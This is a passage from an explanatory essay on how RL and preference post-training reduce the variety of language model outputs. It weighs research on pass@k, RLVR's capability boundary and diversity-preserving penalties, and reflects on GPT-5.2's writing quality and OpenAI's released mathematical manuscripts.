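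One proposal is to prevent the loss of default variety during training. The developer decides how often each view should appear, and training adds a penalty for departing from that mix. At the optimum, the share of each view is proportional to a weighted geometric average of the developer's target and the share that ordinary preference tuning would produce. If ordinary tuning would give one view 99% of the time, the target is an even split and the two count equally, the result is about 91% to 9%. With nine times as much weight on the target, it is about 61% to 39%. In a preliminary test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method moved the model's views on one value closer to the target while training still raised the reward on another. The answers within each view provably keep the proportions that ordinary tuning gives them, so a reader would see both sides of a question more often,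 but the case for each side would be as repetitive as before.

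## Whether a less varied model is also less inventive

Tuning usually reduces variety, but it can also make individual answers more original. The tuned model that Padmakumar and colleagues tested wrote more original lines of poetry than its base model. Inventiveness here means the ability to produce one good new thing, which a model can keep even as its outputs become less varied. Variety still helps, because a model that always tries the same approach fails wherever that approach doesn't work.

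### One attempt and many

Researchers mostly study the connection between variety and inventiveness on problems whose solutions a program can check. They compare pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, with pass@*k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

Suppose model A always solves 60 of 100 problems and never solves the other 40, while model B has a 30% chance of solving each of the 100.

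| Attempts per problem | Problems A solves | Problems B solves, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 60 | 51 |
| 3 | 60 | 66 |
| 8 | 60 | 94 |
| 16 | 60 | 99.7 |

Training that turned B into A would double its score on an ordinary test but leave it unable to solve 40 problems that B can sometimes solve. A is the better model for someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones, but someone who can check answers does better with B given three or more attempts.

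Pass@*k* measures how many problems a model can solve within *k* attempts, not how varied its solutions are. The value of *k* also has to be realistic, since with enough attempts even random typing would produce every correct answer.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems in one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RLVR version. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the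 share solved within 256 attempts kept falling.

A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning, and is more likely to do so at least once in 128 attempts than in one. The researchers therefore checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RLVR model for 23 of its 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

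Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without teaching it new ones. The base model could solve nearly every problem that the RLVR model could on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. It also gave high probability to the RLVR model's solutions, though that test covered only two problems. Raising the temperature until the RLVR model's outputs were as random as the base model's let it solve slightly more problems given many attempts, but still fewer than the base model. Adding a small KL penalty left the share of problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) about the same and made the share solved within 128 attempts (pass@128) much lower.

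Yue and colleagues also tested a model trained on the worked solutions of a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1. It solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Training on a teacher's examples also removed 62% of the variety in the Think line of Olmo 3. Yue and colleagues did not measure how varied their model's answers were, but if it lost variety as Think did, then a single training step can make a model's answers more alike while helping it solve more problems. That would be evidence against equating variety with inventiveness.

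### Whether training can add anything new

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) disputes the conclusion that RLVR teaches nothing new, arguing that larger losses hide the gains.

Their argument starts from how RLVR distributes training across problems. Training usually draws about eight answers per problem. If one of the eight is correct, the model's chance of success is roughly one in eight, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts is 1 − (7/8)^256, which is within about 10^−15 of 1. More training on that problem can barely raise that second chance, but it still concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours. In their run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the share of training spent on problems the model solved seven or eight times out of eight rose from 16 to 64%. Between the 5th and the 20th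 pass through the data, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose from 37.3 to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6%. Because pass@256 fell by nearly five points with almost no gain in pass@1, the later model was below the frontier.

Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during training, though more went from solved to unsolved. This is only moderate evidence of new ability, because a model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts will still fail 256 in a row about 28% of the time. The base model may therefore have been able to solve some of the "new" problems from the start. In a second experiment, which avoids this difficulty, the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on both hard tests.

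They turned this into a method that weights each problem by how much it could still add to the model's reach. With their settings, a problem the model fails in all eight attempts has a weight of 6, one it solves once has a weight of about 2.1, and training skips any problem it solves four or more times. The table gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
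| Base | 64.5, 96.2 | 7.4, 53.3 |
| GRPO, the standard algorithm | 77.5, 93.0 | 10.8, 46.7 |
| Weighted method | 75.6, 96.6 | 9.9, 63.3 |

The weighted method keeps most of GRPO's gain in first-attempt accuracy, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge some loss, and it keeps the base model's full ability to solve problems over many attempts. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 53.3% to 63.3% is three more problems solved. Chen and colleagues tested the method on only one training set, with models of about 7 billion parameters.

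Under GRPO, a model can't learn from eight attempts that are all wrong, because none scores above or below the group's average. Chen and colleagues give wrong answers a negative reward instead, which pushes the model away from what it has just tried and towards something else.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, fill the same gap with a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they find problems that a model solves rarely or not at all in 256 attempts and fine-tune it on worked solutions to about 20 of them. Then they run ordinary GRPO. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The loss from standard training was far smaller than in the work of Yue and colleagues, and adding a small number of outside examples had a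 much larger effect than the training method alone.

A clear case of a model learning something it could not do before comes from a puzzle game. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) rewrote *Manufactoria*, a 2010 Flash game about sorting robots, in their own programming notation, so no model could have seen solutions in its training text. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of the problems in one family within 128 attempts. Plain reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and after this warm-up they returned to all-or-nothing rewards. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose sharply, and the final model could solve all 100 test problems.

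This result refutes the claim that reinforcement learning can never take a model beyond its starting point, but it is weaker evidence about invention in general. In another task, writing programs that simulate bouncing balls, the trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations of skills they had practised separately. They did poorly when a problem required an unconventional solution, such as noticing that a special starting position makes the motion repeat forever.

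Longer training might also help. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that RLVR first narrows the range of a model's outputs and later widens it. Likelier tokens get larger updates, so a rare token's probability hardly changes at first, even if the token leads to the best solution. Once the most likely tokens approach 100%, their probability stops rising, and the rare token can gain probability from them whenever the model happens to pick it. But the derivation covers only a single choice of token, and in the experiment by Chen and colleagues pass@256 was still lower after 20 passes than after five, so developers can't count on the widening. According to the more cautious consensus described in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), training sharpens what the base model already does and may unlock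 new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

### Rehearsing old answers

If training makes a model lose solutions it could once find, one remedy is to penalize it for dropping them. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss to the reverse KL penalty, which does little to stop a model dropping solutions, and to the common practice of using no penalty at all. The paper instead uses a forward KL penalty or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a compromise between forward and reverse KL. The penalty applies only to problems that the starting model nearly always solves, which leaves the model free to explore on the rest.

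Llama 3.1 8B was trained to write database queries and tested on Bird, which resembles the training data, and on Spider, which doesn't. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with a single answer, for which the model picked its most likely token at each step, and the percentage solved within 16 attempts.

| Model | Bird, single answer | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, single answer | Spider, 16 attempts |
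|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| JS, applied to every problem | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

The new penalties beat GRPO in every column, so a better trade-off than GRPO's was possible. But they still lose some old solutions, and with 16 attempts the starting model is ahead of both. Only the version in the last row beats the starting model on Bird, and its single answers are worse than GRPO's. At least among these methods, there seems to be a trade-off between getting the first answer right and keeping every old solution.

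The direction of the penalty also matters less than the paper's title implies. On Bird, reverse and forward KL did about equally well. The forward penalty is in effect ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers the starting model gave earlier, which the researchers describe as rehearsal, and this rehearsal may be what helps.

Forward KL helped most on mathematics, which the training did not cover. The starting model averaged 60.4% on six sets of mathematics problems, with several attempts allowed. After training on database queries, it averaged 52.4% with GRPO, 48.5% with reverse KL and 61.0% with forward KL. When Li and colleagues trained models on mathematics itself, GRPO lowered Llama's average over several attempts from 55.1 to 51.8% but raised that of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 65.4 to 67.7%.

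Training a model to keep several approaches can also improve the best answer it finds. *Beyond Mode Collapse* tests this on optimisation problems such as route planning, where acceptable solutions are plentiful but nearly optimal ones are rare, so a model that settles early on a decent solution can miss a better one. The method adds a term that pulls the model's probabilities for a group of answers towards shares based on their rewards, so that one good solution doesn't crowd out the others. Its solutions scored 43.9% for quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. The gain on mathematics was 2%.

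### When creativity means variety

In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) offer a theory of how training for correctness removes approaches. They treat training as a flow of probability between complete solutions and work out how the probabilities of two correct solutions change under three training methods.

STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own correct answers, makes the more probable of two correct solutions increasingly dominant. The logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities grows at a rate equal to the difference between the probabilities divided by the total probability of correct answers. If the probabilities are 30% and 20% and there is no other correct solution, the rate is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, and it increases as the gap widens. Under GRPO the ratio stays constant on average, but the random choice of training samples can shift it either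 way, and nothing corrects these shifts, so one solution can eventually disappear. DPO pulls the two towards equal probability, whether or not they differ in substance.

The GRPO result conflicts with the analysis by Sinha and colleagues, in which the more common of two correct answers gains probability faster. The two theories make different assumptions about how an update changes probabilities, and real networks don't exactly match either set of assumptions. Random drift would help to explain why some runs in the 1-or-2 experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues could end on the number the model was initially less likely to choose. The DPO result is harder to reconcile with measurements, because DPO reduced variety in Olmo 3 Instruct and in the older Olmo models.

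As a remedy, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar add two terms to the objective, one that rewards entropy and one that penalises putting probability on solutions that resemble each other. They prove that training then settles on a single stable mix that keeps many solutions. In their theory, most of the trade-off therefore comes from the objective, despite the paper's title. The developer still has to define resemblance, and an entropy reward on its own also preserves wrong answers, so they discuss limiting the diversity terms to correct ones.

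The two researchers define creativity as keeping a diverse portfolio of useful strategies. A loss of variety is therefore a loss of creativity by definition, so their theory can't show that a less varied model is less inventive. They chose this definition on the grounds that a single strategy will eventually fail on some problem, and the evidence on pass@*k* supports that.

### GPT-5.2's writing

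In January 2026 a user told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that GPT-5.2's prose was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of the older GPT-4.5. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," and explained that OpenAI had "limited bandwidth" and had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering (Search Engine Journal, 2026, *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*). Wilkins (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Oops*, asks whether making models better in one domain will start to make them worse in others.

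Altman attributes the trade-off to the company's limited resources. Staff who work on coding are not working on prose, and a larger team could do both. This explanation is also more comfortable for a chief executive than the alternative, that training for reasoning damages the model's writing. The experiments with database queries show that such damage can happen, since training on one skill lowered Llama's score on another by eight points with no staff shortage involved. But rehearsal prevented the loss, so even damage inside the model may depend on whether anyone makes the effort to protect the neglected skill.

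The writing of OpenAI's later models would be a better test. Altman promised that future GPT-5 versions would be "much better" at writing than GPT-4.5, and he expects even models built for coding to write well. If one model leads at both coding and writing, the trade-off came from how OpenAI divided its resources. GPT-5.5 still repeated the same Chilean city when Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked for a random one, but that result concerns variety, and the complaint about GPT-5.2 was that each answer read badly. Altman's remarks can't answer the question, but blind ratings of stories by GPT-4.5, GPT-5.2 and a current model would answer it directly.

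### Hundreds of new results from one prompt

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt telling it to resolve the problem even if it was "open". The manuscripts form 372 families of related results, so the model solved or advanced roughly one problem in eleven. According to Proof of Atlas, as cited by Mowshowitz, the results covered 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics. *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that each result took about three hours of computing on average.

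OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day, according to *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026). Many of the other manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, but none of these three did.

These results are new by any ordinary standard. One is a way to multiply whole numbers slightly faster than a limit that, Mowshowitz notes, very few people expected anyone to break. Another overturned a long-held belief about colouring graphs. They contradict Cropley's claim that language models can't exceed amateur creativity and show that a model can still find something new after extensive post-training.

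They don't show that a narrow model is as inventive as a varied one, because nobody outside OpenAI can measure how varied this model's attempts are. In three hours of computing on a single prompt, a model can try an approach, notice that it fails and start another, so variety within one long attempt may help it as variety across attempts helps a weaker model. After an earlier OpenAI model disproved a geometry conjecture by Paul Erdős in May 2026, *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* (Understanding AI, 2026) said one strength of such models is that they work through tedious strategies that probably won't succeed. It also judged that the proof combined existing ideas from several fields and introduced no new technique. Much human invention combines existing ideas too, and Varshney's theorem covers this kind of creativity.

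### Why proofs are a special case

A low success rate matters less in mathematics than in fiction, because a checker can separate a proof from a failed attempt. OpenAI's model failed to make progress on about ten problems out of eleven, but this wasted little besides computing time. A publisher who received 4,000 novels, one in eleven of them excellent, would have to read them all to find the good ones. Automatic judges would be of limited help, since Jiang and colleagues found that reward models agree least with people on answers of similar quality.

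Checking answers also changes what training rewards. Mint (2026), in *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, attributes the speed of progress in mathematics partly to answers being right or wrong, which lets models learn from their mistakes. A correct proof gets the same reward whether it is strange or familiar. But stories are judged by raters, and if raters lean towards the familiar, training will discourage the unusual choices that might have made a story original.

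The demand for variety also depends on the task. A thousand people who ask for a proof of a theorem can all use the same one, but a thousand readers want more than one story. On contested questions, a less varied model could do more harm. If it found a brilliant new argument for one side of a dispute and gave it to everyone, each reader would learn something new, but the public would hear less of the other side.

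Even in mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean measures only part of what people want. It can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that anyone has learned from it why the theorem is true. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *Slopocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians earn credit for solving problems, even though what matters is the new understanding that solved problems stand for.
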